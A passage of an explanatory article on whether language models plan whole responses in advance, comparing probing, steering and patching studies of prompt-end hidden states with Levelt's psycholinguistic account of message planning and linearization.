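# Planning a whole response in advance: language model hidden states compared with human message planning

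## How language models and people produce a response

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it to predict the next piece from everything that came before, with no separate step for making an outline. Yet researchers can often use the numbers a model computes while reading a question to estimate how long its reply will be, and sometimes what its final answer will be, before it writes the first word. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have long described a stage of speaking that looks similar, in which a person decides what to say before finding the words. Response-level planning means settling properties of a whole response before producing it. Researchers disagree about whether language models do this in any sense a psycholinguist would recognise.

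Suppose a visitor outside a railway station asks a passer-by the way to the museum. The passer-by answers, "Go down this street as far as the church and turn left. Cross the bridge. The museum is the brick building on the far side, about ten minutes from here." A second visitor types the same question into a chatbot, and the model produces the same three sentences.

Before saying "Go", the passer-by had presumably worked out which museum the visitor meant, and she must have had at least the first part of the route in mind. It is much less clear whether she had already chosen the church over the bank next door as a landmark, or knew that she would finish with the walking time. Asking her would not help much, since speakers usually know what they wanted to say but have little access to the steps that turned it into words. The model's "Go" could begin directions to almost anywhere. Information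 about the church and the bridge may already have been present in the model's internal numbers when it produced that word, or the model may have computed it only when the directions reached a landmark. The text would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one happened.

### From prompt to reply

A model's input and output are made of tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. When the museum question arrives, software splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The prompt usually also includes the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot, placed before the question.

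These lists of numbers then pass up through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in an earlier draft of the same textbook. The list at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Each layer changes it by addition:

new state = old state + output of the attention step + output of the feedforward step

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that each state is a sum of contributions from all the earlier components, which lets researchers separate those contributions.

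The feedforward step processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes scores against that token and every earlier one, turns them into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the last word could still refer to the chicken or the road, and the hidden state at "it" draws on both.

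Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the last token of the prompt is the first that can draw on the entire prompt. Studies of planning examine this prompt-end state more than any other, because at that point the model has read the whole question and written none of the answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the last token's state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" after "So long and thanks for" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, say "all", adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the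 procedure for the next token. The reply ends when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token.

At each step, a language model can use the hidden states it computed at earlier tokens as well as the text so far. Those states do not change when new tokens arrive, because attention only looks back. When the model gets to "bridge", the prompt-end state is therefore still available and unchanged. If that state held something about the route, the computation at "bridge" could use it, or it could ignore it and work the route out again from the question. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) use the same property in *How Much is Left?*, a study of response length. They feed finished replies back through the model to recover the states it had while writing them.

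A language model trained to predict the next token may still store information in its hidden states at early tokens for later use. Training adjusts all of the model's weights to reduce its average error over every position in a text, and this average also falls when an early state makes a later token easier to predict.

Most language models in use generate text from left to right, but DiffusionGemma proposes tokens for many positions at once and revises them over a series of steps, which makes its estimate of the reply's length visible. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a case in which the prompt was "Explain how photosynthesis works, in 2 sentences". After the first step, the model gave almost 100 percent probability to padding, an empty filler, at every position beyond 55, although much of the wording was still uncertain. The finished reply had 50 tokens. The phrase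 "in 2 sentences" presumably contributed a good deal to the early estimate. A left-to-right model doesn't display a length estimate in this way, so researchers have to get one from its hidden states.

### One prompt, many replies

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, so the same model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the first large study to look for plans in prompt-end states, generated its replies this way. Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the whole reply before the model writes any of it, but this doesn't mean the model has a plan, since the millionth digit of pi is also fixed before anyone computes it. The more interesting possibility is that the prompt-end state already holds facts about the reply that a simple tool can read without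 running the model further.

Chatbots rarely decode greedily, because doing so produces generic, repetitive text. Instead they sample, which means the software draws the next token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally probable.

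One randomly drawn token can change the rest of a reply. If the model's first token after the museum question is "Take" instead of "Go", the visitor may get a single sentence about a tram. Merzouk and colleagues measured the effect on length by having Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, answer each question in a set of grade-school maths problems ten times. On average, a reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens. A tool that reads only the prompt-end state can't predict the draws, so at best it can estimate the middle of the range. Missing one reply's length by about thirty tokens is therefore not evidence that the state lacked information.

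A person would also vary her directions if two visitors asked her on the same afternoon. But researchers can't return her to the instant before "Go" and have her answer ten times from there, which is one reason experiments on speakers differ so much from experiments on models.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. Real states contain thousands of numbers. Imagine one with three, and say that after the museum question they are 2, −1 and 3. With weights of 10, 4 and 8, the predicted length of the reply is

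(2 × 10) + (−1 × 4) + (3 × 8) = 40 tokens.

After "Is the museum open on Mondays?" the state might be 1, 2 and −1, and the same weights give a prediction of 10 + 8 − 8 = 10 tokens. If the two replies turn out to have 34 and 12 tokens, the predictions were 6 too high and 2 too low, and training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors. Researchers train the probe on hundreds or thousands of prompts whose replies they already have, then test it on prompts not used in training.

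Merzouk and colleagues use a single linear layer as their probe so that it has little power to compute the answer itself. Dong and colleagues use a small neural network, which can detect less direct patterns but makes it harder to tell whether the model or the probe computed the answer.

Even a very accurate probe doesn't establish that a model has planned its response. If a user types "briefly, please", a probe could predict a short reply by detecting that request in the hidden state, even if the model hasn't planned any of its answer. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that successful probing shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the hidden states and observe the effects.

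In steering, researchers add a chosen direction (a list of numbers the same size as the hidden state) to the hidden states during generation and compare the output with what the model writes without steering. When Merzouk and colleagues did this at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the direction from their length probe, average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 for unsteered output.

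In patching, researchers replace a hidden state in one run of a model with the state from another run and check whether the output changes to match the other run. For example, a visitor might ask for directions to the museum in one run and to the town hall in another. If copying a state from the museum run into the town hall run made the model give directions to the museum, then that state carried the destination in a form the model uses.

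Steering is weaker evidence of advance planning than patching. It shows that a direction in the model's hidden states can control length, but as Merzouk and colleagues concede, this does not show that the model uses that direction without intervention. A patched state at least comes from the model's own computation. Zhang and colleagues count patching among the strongest evidence about causes, but warn that swapping states can introduce artefacts.

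Four measures of success recur in this research:

- F1 combines the share of a probe's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it catches, and 1 is a perfect score.
- AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values, even if every prediction is too high.
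- Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss: predictions of 6, 3, 4 and 1 for true values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 miss by 2, 0, 2 and 0, an error of 1.

### From intention to speech

Accounts of speaking usually distinguish three stages. In conceptual preparation, the speaker forms a message, the content she intends to express before it has words or grammar. For something as long as a passer-by's directions, this includes selecting several pieces of information and putting them in order, which psycholinguists call macroplanning. In formulation, the passer-by turns each message into language by choosing words, such as "church" rather than "chapel", arranging them according to English grammar, and retrieving their sounds. In articulation, she moves her lips, tongue and other muscles to make the sounds audible. The stages overlap. She can say "as far as the church" while still preparing what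 comes next, so starting to talk does not show that she had the whole route ready.

A language model has no obvious boundary between choosing content and choosing words, since the same stack of layers does both for every token. If it has a counterpart to the speaker's message, that counterpart must be somewhere in the hidden states, mixed in with everything else they carry, and the prompt-end state is a natural place to look first. Dong and colleagues treat better-than-trivial probing at that point as enough to speak of "response planning". Merzouk and colleagues can also predict length from there, but they avoid the word "plan" because their results do not show that the model uses the estimate. The disagreement is only partly about terminology. Suppose someone had probed the model just after the museum question and predicted a church, a bridge and a reply of about 35 tokens. The probe might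 have found a plan, or it might only have given a good forecast of what the model was going to write. Even if it had found a plan, that plan might not resemble what the passer-by had in mind when she began to speak.

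## What counts as planning: theories of speaking and definitions for models

Much of psycholinguists' vocabulary for the early stages of speaking comes from Willem Levelt, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen. Levelt assumed that speakers plan what they say and tried to explain how. Researchers can't assume that language models plan, so their definitions of planning for models are tests of whether it happens.

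### From an intention to a message

In Levelt's account, speaking starts with a communicative intention, which is something the speaker wants to achieve by talking and wants the listener to recognise. The passer-by outside the station wants the visitor to know how to reach the museum. One sentence is rarely enough for this, so in macroplanning she breaks the intention into subgoals. She has to get the visitor to the church, get him across the bridge, and make sure he recognises the museum.

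For each subgoal, she selects information to express. Unless she gives these directions often, she has to find both places in her memory of the town, work out an easy route between them, and choose landmarks that a stranger can spot. She also leaves out much that the visitor can infer. If she tells him to turn left at the church, she doesn't need to add that there is a street on the left. According to the handbook chapter *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use*, speakers usually express their intentions indirectly, as when someone says "It is cold in here" because she wants the listener to close the window.

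Speakers often add comments to the main sequence that aren't steps in it, such as the remark that the museum is "about ten minutes from here". It is harder to say what in the original goal led to these comments.

The passer-by also has to put the information in order. At the end of macroplanning, she has a series of things to tell the visitor: go as far as the church, turn left, cross the bridge, look for the brick building, and allow ten minutes.

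In microplanning she turns each of these into a message. To turn a mental image of a street corner into a message, she has to relate the things in it to one another, and there is always more than one way to do that. *Producing spoken language* (Levelt, 1999) gives the example of a picture of a house and a tree. A speaker can say that the tree is to the left of the house or that the house is to the right of the tree. If the house has a front, the tree may be on the house's right while it is on the speaker's left. The passer-by's "turn left" means left for someone walking towards the church, which is her own right if she is standing with her back to it.

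In microplanning, the passer-by also considers what the visitor already knows. He asked about the museum, so she can make it the topic of her last sentence and present "the brick building" as new information. She also has to choose a tense, because English, unlike Chinese, requires one even when the time is obvious.

All of this depends on a running record of the conversation. It contains what the speaker believes she and the visitor both knew beforehand, what she thinks she has conveyed so far, what the visitor has told her, and what she still intends to say. "The far side" makes sense only because she has just mentioned the bridge. What she still intends to say is probably the closest thing in the theory to what researchers hope to find in a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt.

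Microplanning can begin before macroplanning is complete. Levelt compares the overlapping stages to roof tiles, because a speaker organises the content of the next phrase while still uttering the current one. The theory therefore does not specify how much of the reply is ready at "Go", which is a question for experiments.

In *The ability to speak*, Levelt (1995) writes that, of all the components of his model, the state of knowledge is "worst" for the one that handles conceptual preparation. He adds that treating the choice of content as a single process that researchers can isolate from the rest of human intelligence is certainly an oversimplification. In his 1999 chapter, he reported that working models of conceptual preparation had hardly advanced in ten years, and that most of the progress had come from engineers building software to generate text. Macroplanning is therefore a less reliable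 standard for language models than its list of steps suggests, although the evidence for one part of it, ordering, is stronger than for the rest.

### The linearization problem

A speaker can express only roughly one thing at a time, but what she knows often has no built-in order. In *The speaker's linearization problem*, Levelt (1981) uses the term "linearization problem" for the task of deciding what to say first and what to say next. Events are easy to order because speakers tend to describe them chronologically and listeners assume that they have. "She married and became pregnant" contains the same two facts as "she became pregnant and married", but a listener will infer a different order of events from each. A speaker who departs from chronological order usually signals it with a word such as "after".

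Spaces are harder to describe, since the rooms of a flat have no set order. People usually describe their homes by imagining a tour and mentioning each room as they reach it. The passer-by's job is fairly simple, because a route already runs from a start to a destination. But she may not think of its parts in the order she says them. She might think of the bridge first, because it is next to the museum, and work back to the station. She then has to rearrange the route for the visitor.

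To study more difficult cases, Levelt gave people patterns of coloured dots connected by horizontal and vertical lines, with an arrow showing which dot to start from. Speakers had to describe each pattern so that the next participant could draw it from a tape recording. Many patterns branched, so a speaker who described one branch had to remember to go back and describe the other.

A simplified version uses shapes. A star at the bottom connects upwards to a triangle. To the left of the triangle is a square. To its right is a circle, and beyond the circle a diamond. Speakers go from the star to the triangle, describe the square, say something like "back to the triangle", and finish with the circle and the diamond. Levelt derives this order from three principles:

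- Connectivity: move to an item with a direct connection to the current one.
- Stack: at a dead end, go back to the most recent junction that still has an undescribed branch.
- Simplest first: at a junction, begin with the simplest branch.

Speakers seem to start with the simplest branch because it leaves them less to remember. A speaker who describes the square first has to remember the triangle while she describes one shape. If she starts with the circle, she has to remember the triangle while she describes two. When both branches have the same number of dots, the number of junctions matters. If the right branch is a plain line and the left one contains another junction, a speaker who starts on the left will at some point have to remember two junctions, while one who starts on the right never has to remember more than one. In both situations, speakers preferred the order that left them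 less to remember.

Speakers almost always followed the stack principle, but they returned to junctions in different ways. About two-thirds jumped straight there, and the rest went back through the dots they had already named. Levelt also found that two-thirds used words such as "up" and "right", as if following their own gaze across the pattern, while a third gave turns as if they were walking through it, as the passer-by does. With this procedure, people tend to leave dots out when part of a pattern is not connected to the rest.

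Choosing the simpler branch requires a speaker to look ahead a little, because she has to know something about both branches before she describes either. But the whole pattern is in front of her, so she can wait until she gets to the junction to compare them. An observer who knew the three principles could write down the order of the entire description before she started speaking, but that would not show that she had already worked it out herself.

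The task also removes most of macroplanning. The experimenter supplies the goal and the speaker must mention every dot, so she decides only the order. Levelt expected other kinds of talk to involve more and different principles, and could only hope that their number was finite.

### Four positions on language models

Dong and colleagues define response planning by what a probe can predict. They write *g*(*y*) for an attribute of a finished response *y*, where *g* is a rule that turns the response into a number or a label. For the museum reply, *g* might count the tokens, or return "yes" if the reply mentions a bridge. The probe receives only *H*, the hidden states from the prompt, and has to predict the attribute:

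probe(*H*) → *g*(*y*)

If the predictions are better than trivial, they conclude that the model has planned its response. The attribute has to be global, meaning it must not be identifiable from the first token and ideally depends on the whole response. For example, "mentions a bridge" would qualify, but "begins with 'Go'" would not, because the first token reveals it.

Some of the attributes that Dong and colleagues accept would be odd things to plan, such as whether the model's answer to an exam question will match the answer key. A teacher may be able to predict that a student will get a question wrong, but the student has not usually planned to do so. Dong and colleagues leave it to later research to test whether the information in the prompt states influences the response.

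In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of whether models plan in a human sense. Under their Planning Decodability Hypothesis, a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph or a whole document, if researchers can decode information about content at that scale from the model's activations before the model generates it. The decoding can be done at a paragraph break in the middle of a response. Pochinkov and colleagues try to reconstruct the upcoming content itself, whereas Dong and colleagues predict one attribute at a time, and they accept any decoding method that performs better than chance.

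They themselves raise two problems with the hypothesis. A sufficiently complex probe might use correlations to infer a plan that the model doesn't have. If decoding fails, the model may still have a plan that the method could not detect.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject decodability as a criterion. Planning, they argue, means reasoning about the steps towards a goal, and finding the goal in a model's hidden states doesn't show that any such reasoning took place. In their definition, a model plans a token or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

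- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept later on, beyond the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write text that prepares the way for it.

One of their examples is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might continue with "an accountant". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant", it meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would presumably have written "is" whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning. In the museum directions, a representation of the museum would meet both conditions if it made the model write "turn left" at the church,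 where a different destination would have made it write "turn right".

Merzouk and colleagues decline to call their length estimate a plan. They don't define planning, but they specify what evidence is missing. Researchers would have to patch the relevant hidden states, or remove the model's natural activity along the probe's direction, and see whether the length of the response changed. This requirement amounts to a forward condition for a property of the whole response.

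### Counting in twos

Hanna and Ameisen give a counterexample to the idea that a model is planning if its future tokens can be decoded from its hidden states. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning, because the model only has to add 2 to the number it has just written.

The definition in Dong and colleagues' paper has some protection against this. If the model writes the same sequence every time, predicting it is trivial. If the prompt supplies a starting number, the first token of the response gives the rest away, so the attribute isn't global. The protection fails when the prompt supplies the last number instead. Suppose users ask a model to count in twos from 0 to some even number *N*. Every reply begins with 0, so the first token reveals nothing about the length, but a correct reply always contains

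*N*/2 + 1

numbers, which is 11 when *N* is 20 and 21 when *N* is 40. A linear probe that finds *N* in the prompt-end state only has to halve it and add 1. By the definition, the model has planned the length of its response, when it may have done no more than read the question.

Merzouk and colleagues' data include a very similar case, in which prompts ask a model to count up or down between 0 and a number no higher than 300. These prompts don't undermine their claim, which is only that the length is decodable.

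The counting example is a bigger problem for Pochinkov and colleagues' hypothesis. The next paragraph of even numbers can be decoded, so the hypothesis would count this as planning at the scale of a paragraph. Their concern about complex probes doesn't address this case, because a very simple probe would succeed. One solution would be to require that a probe outperform a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt. In the counting example, the predictor would do just as well as the probe, so the probe's success would no longer be evidence of planning. But this requirement could also exclude real plans. Someone who knew the town could guess from the visitor's question alone that the passer-by would mention the church and the bridge, but the passer-by might still have planned to mention them.

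Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition excludes the original sequence. If researchers altered whatever the model represented about 6 while it was writing 0, it would still get to 6 by adding 2 to 4. The version with a last number is harder to exclude, because changing 20 to 40 in the hidden states would presumably make the model count on to 40. A representation of 40 would then have caused a later token.

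It is debatable whether it would also meet the backward condition. The model writes the same numbers up to 18 for both targets, so writing them doesn't prepare for 40 in particular. But it writes 22 to 38 only because it has not yet reached 40. Hanna and Ameisen concede that the backward condition is hard to quantify, since the same text can suit many different words.

### Would a speaker's plan pass?

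Macroplanning is a causal notion. The passer-by says "turn left" because she wants the visitor to end up at the museum. If someone could change her intended destination to the town hall before she said "Go", both the turns and the destination in her directions might change. Her plan for the destination should therefore meet both the forward and the backward condition.

Her plan for the church might not meet the backward condition, even if she had chosen it as a landmark from the start. "Go down this street as far as the" could just as well be followed by "bank". Since none of her earlier words prepare for "church", the condition would exclude something she had planned.

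The two conditions also cover cases that have little to do with macroplanning. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, and in Levelt's account sounds belong to formulation. A model could satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition by correctly writing "an" before "accountant", without planning anything longer than a phrase.

Decodability is a looser test, and macroplanning would presumably satisfy it if researchers could decode a speaker's thoughts well enough. Suppose the passer-by starts talking with only the destination and the first stretch of the route in mind, which is normal in macroplanning. A decoder would detect the museum and perhaps the church, but not the bridge. Dong and colleagues' approach allows for such a partial plan because it treats each attribute separately. The reference to scale in Pochinkov and colleagues' hypothesis fits even better, since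 a speaker can have planned her next instruction without having planned the whole reply.

The definitions for models mostly lack a goal. For Levelt, a goal is an effect on the listener, such as the visitor knowing the way. Neither decodability definition requires a goal. Hanna and Ameisen require one, but theirs is a word or concept that the model is going to write, and it need not serve any further purpose.

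Selection means choosing some information over other information that would also have worked. Dong and colleagues' content attributes, such as which animal will appear in a story, capture the outcome of a choice, and so does a reconstructed paragraph. Neither can show that the model could have used the bank as a landmark but chose the church. Meeting Hanna and Ameisen's conditions establishes that a chosen concept has effects, but not that the model had alternatives to it.

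Order receives slightly more attention. Dong and colleagues include the number of reasoning steps in a response among their attributes, but not the order of those steps. Pochinkov and colleagues leave order out of their hypothesis, but they score whether the points come in the right order when they try to decode the outline of a whole document. Hanna and Ameisen require earlier text to prepare for a later word, which is a kind of ordering, but it concerns one target at a time. A model might have the church, the bridge and the museum in its hidden states when it writes "Go", and work out their order only as it writes. It could satisfy any of these definitions without having solved the linearization problem in advance.

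## Probes that read six features of a response from the prompt

Dong and colleagues count any better-than-trivial prediction from a model's prompt states as planning. The value of their results therefore depends on which features they predicted, which states they used and what they counted as trivial. They chose six features of a response and, for each one, took prompts from two existing collections so that they could train a probe on one and test it on the other.

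| Feature of the response | What the model has to do | Prompt collections |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Reply to a general request | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Animal in a story | Add one sentence that introduces a new animal | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in one short sentence, then choose | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
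| Correctness of an answer | Analyse a difficult question, then choose | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Correctness of a stance | Discuss a statement in one short sentence, then support it or express doubt | CREAK, FEVER |

They describe length and steps as structure, the animal and the multiple-choice answer as content, and the two kinds of correctness as behaviour. They call the correctness of an answer "answer confidence", which is misleading because the label records whether the answer matched the answer key, not how confident the model was.

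The main experiments used base and tuned versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Base models are trained only to continue text, while tuned models are trained further to follow instructions. Because base models don't reliably do what a prompt asks, Dong and colleagues gave them a few worked examples to imitate.

For every prompt, the researchers saved the hidden states from all layers, let the model write its greedy reply, and labelled the reply. They then removed replies that made the label unclear or the prediction too easy. In the story task, they removed replies with no animal, with several animals, or with an animal in the first two words. They kept the four most common animals for each model and balanced the number of replies for each animal. A random guess would therefore be right one time in four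 for the animal, compared with one in five for the multiple-choice answer and one in two for both kinds of correctness.

Each probe was a small neural network that computed between 1 and 1,024 intermediate values from a hidden state and combined them into a prediction. Of the examples, 60 percent were used for training, 20 percent for validation, which normally means choosing settings, and 20 percent for the final test.

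### How well the probes did

Dong and colleagues report rank correlations for length and reasoning steps, which measure how well a probe orders replies from shortest to longest, or from fewest steps to most. In the table below, "same" means the test prompts came from the collection used in training (UltraChat for length, GSM8K for steps), and "new" means they came from the other collection.

| Model | Length, same | Length, new | Steps, same | Steps, new |
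|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

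The probes clearly pick up some information about the response, but their predictions are much less accurate when the prompts change. For the length of tuned Qwen2's replies, the share of variation that the predictions account for (the squared correlation) falls from 72 percent to 41 percent. Some of what the probes learned was therefore specific to UltraChat.

Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn to plan content and behaviour in their original training, while planning structure needs tuning as well. Their results support this for length, where every tuned model scores well above its base version, but not for reasoning steps. On that feature, base Qwen2 scores slightly higher than tuned Qwen2 on familiar prompts, and every base model does at least as well as its tuned version on new prompts. Perhaps tuning mainly makes the length of replies more regular, since a base model has had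 less training in where to end a reply.

For the animal, the multiple-choice answer and both kinds of correctness, the probes beat random guessing on familiar and new prompts alike.

Length and steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the multiple-choice answer from later ones. Correctness was about equally easy to predict from any layer after the first few. Its probes needed about 8 intermediate values, compared with 16 for structure and 32 for content. Dong and colleagues argue that features that build up over many layers must come from learned computation, not simple statistical correlations. This is probably right, but the computation might be part of understanding the prompt rather than planning the response. Recognizing that a question is about surgery, or that it is hard, also takes several layers.

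To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested ten tuned models from four families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on the length and animal tasks. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models. This pattern did not hold across families, and the probes could do worse on a larger model from one developer than on a smaller one from another.

### The dip in the middle of a reply

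Dong and colleagues also applied two of their probes, for the animal in a story and for the correctness of an answer, at several points during a reply. In the story task, they stopped just before the animal's name. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first represents an overview of the reply, then mainly the next few words, and then the larger goal again as the text makes it clearer.

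A simpler explanation may lie in the probes' training data. Dong and colleagues used hidden states from the end of the prompt. To get more data, they also cut replies off several tokens before the important part, such as the animal's name or the chosen option, and added the hidden states from those points. The training data therefore presumably included few states from in between. A probe often does badly on kinds of states missing from its training data, even when those states contain the information. Separating these explanations would require training a new probe for each point in the reply.

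The extra examples also make the main scores harder to interpret, because the test data included them too. For length, these examples cut the reply off shortly before its end. If the label was then the number of tokens remaining, a probe could raise its correlation just by distinguishing nearly finished replies from ones that had not begun. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of these examples they included or how the probes did without them. Their basic finding about length is fairly well supported, since Merzouk and colleagues also predict length from the prompt-end state, but a correlation of 0.85 may overstate how much information about length that state contains.

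It is also unclear how they chose the layer and the size of the probe. A 32-layer model and 11 probe sizes give 352 combinations of these hyperparameters, and they report "the test scores for the best hyperparameters". Choosing the best combination on the validation data is standard practice, but if they chose it on the test data, some of the score is luck. Luck can't explain a correlation above 0.8, but it could matter for a feature that the probes predict only a little better than chance.

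### Asking the model instead

In separate runs, Dong and colleagues asked the models to predict their own replies. Tuned models had to predict how many tokens their answer would contain, or which animal they would choose. Base models saw a few examples with the correct lengths filled in. Their estimates were about as good as random guesses, and sometimes worse. The tuned models did only slightly better, and still much worse than the probes.

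Dong and colleagues take this gap as evidence that models hold more information about their plans than they can express, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained on a large set of the model's own replies with their exact lengths, whereas a tuned model got no such feedback and had to answer in tokens, a unit that people rarely use in the text it learned from. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and therefore the hidden states. A model asked to name the animal in advance may choose a different one than it would if it simply continued the story.

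The result shows that a model's own estimate is a poor substitute for a probe. If a model's output predicts that its answer will take 200 tokens, this is little evidence of how long the answer will be or of what the model's hidden states contain.

### How far ahead the probes look

Several of the tasks elicit much shorter responses than the phrase "planning a whole response" suggests. The story prompt gives the model an opening sentence and asks for exactly one more. When the opening was about a big car named Dependable, one model's reply began, "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot". "Parrot" is the tenth word, so a probe that predicts it from the prompt is predicting about one clause ahead.

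The multiple-choice task is similar. One question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options include a race track, populated areas and the desert. The model explains, "He wants to be around people, so he would go to a populated area", and then picks option B, so the explanation states the answer before the letter appears. The question is also easy enough that the model, like most people, may well have worked out the answer by the time it finished reading. Testing whether a model's answer is already fixed before a long chain of reasoning would require harder problems.

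Length is the main exception. Replies in that task could run to 1,000 tokens, so a probe that predicts length well at the end of the prompt is predicting where the reply will stop, up to 1,000 tokens later. But length is also the least informative of the six features about content.

### A low bar for "trivial"

Dong and colleagues were concerned that a probe could take a shortcut. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions in English or French to match the question, a probe could distinguish an eventual "oui" from an eventual "yes" by detecting the language of the first token, without any information about the model's decision. They therefore asked for an explanation before the answer, so that the first token would reveal little.

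This precaution controls for the first word of the reply but not for the prompt. For the four features with fixed categories, they compared the probes only with random guessing. They did not report how well a predictor could do from the text of the prompt alone, which later work on response length does report.

Such a predictor might do very well. One of the maths problems says that Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 fewer than half as many coconut trees, and asks how many trees he has altogether. The wording implies three calculations: halve 60, subtract 5, and add the result to 60, so anyone can estimate the number of steps without seeing the model's hidden states. In the story task, an opening sentence about a pond makes a duck or a frog more likely than a parrot.

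A probe trained to predict whether a model's stance will be correct may instead be detecting whether the statement is true. The label is positive if the model supports a true statement or doubts a false one. If a model supported every statement, the label would be positive for only the true ones, and a probe could score perfectly by detecting truth even though the stance never varied. Real models don't support everything, but the more often a model agrees, the more the label reflects the truth of the statement rather than the model's reply.

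Dong and colleagues had eight models, so they could have tested whether the probe was detecting a decision by using Mistral's hidden states to predict which animal Llama-3 would choose after the same opening sentence. Mistral's states encode the pond in that sentence, but they can't encode a decision made by Llama-3. If they predicted the animal as well as Llama-3's own states did, there would be little reason to think the probe was detecting a decision. If Llama-3's states did much better, that would be evidence of something specific to the model.

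### Predicting the answer to save the work

The same ambiguity affects a study with a more practical aim. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) wanted to avoid generating text when a probe could predict the outcome. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an explanation before each answer. They trained linear probes to predict the answer from the model's state in layer 18 of 32 at the last token of the prompt.

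One question asked whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The model first explained that osteoclasts break down bone tissue, and then chose the second option. If the probe could predict this choice confidently enough, the software would return it immediately. Otherwise the model would write its explanation as usual.

To decide what counts as confident enough, Ashok and May used held-out questions. The probe gives a probability to each possible answer. They looked for the lowest threshold at which

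correct predictions above the threshold ÷ all predictions above the threshold ≥ 0.9

Suppose the probe gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.8 on 40 held-out questions and is correct on 36 of them, which is exactly 90 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would add 15 questions but only 11 correct predictions, making 47 out of 55, or about 85 percent. The threshold therefore stays at 0.8. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is true.

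The 90 percent accuracy is better understood as a target than as a guarantee. Ashok and May describe it as a provable guarantee on errors, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction, which does offer guarantees when new questions resemble the held-out ones. But their rule picks a threshold by its observed accuracy, and a threshold that achieved 90 percent on one set of questions can achieve less on the next. In one of their tests, accuracy was 84 percent.

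The method cut the computation used for generation by 65 percent on average across 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic language and fact-checking. Average accuracy rose slightly, and the largest loss on any dataset was under 1.4 percentage points. Probes trained only on other datasets saved 81 percent of the computation but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

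Accuracy rose even though the probes only imitate the model. Ashok and May found that the probes tended to mispredict the model on questions the model got wrong anyway, so some of the probes' mistakes replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

They also tried to predict behaviour other than the choice of an answer:

- **Declining to answer:** the probes made a confident prediction for 15 percent of the questions in one dataset and 44 percent in another, and for 83 percent of a set of harmful and harmless requests. More than 90 percent of these predictions were right.
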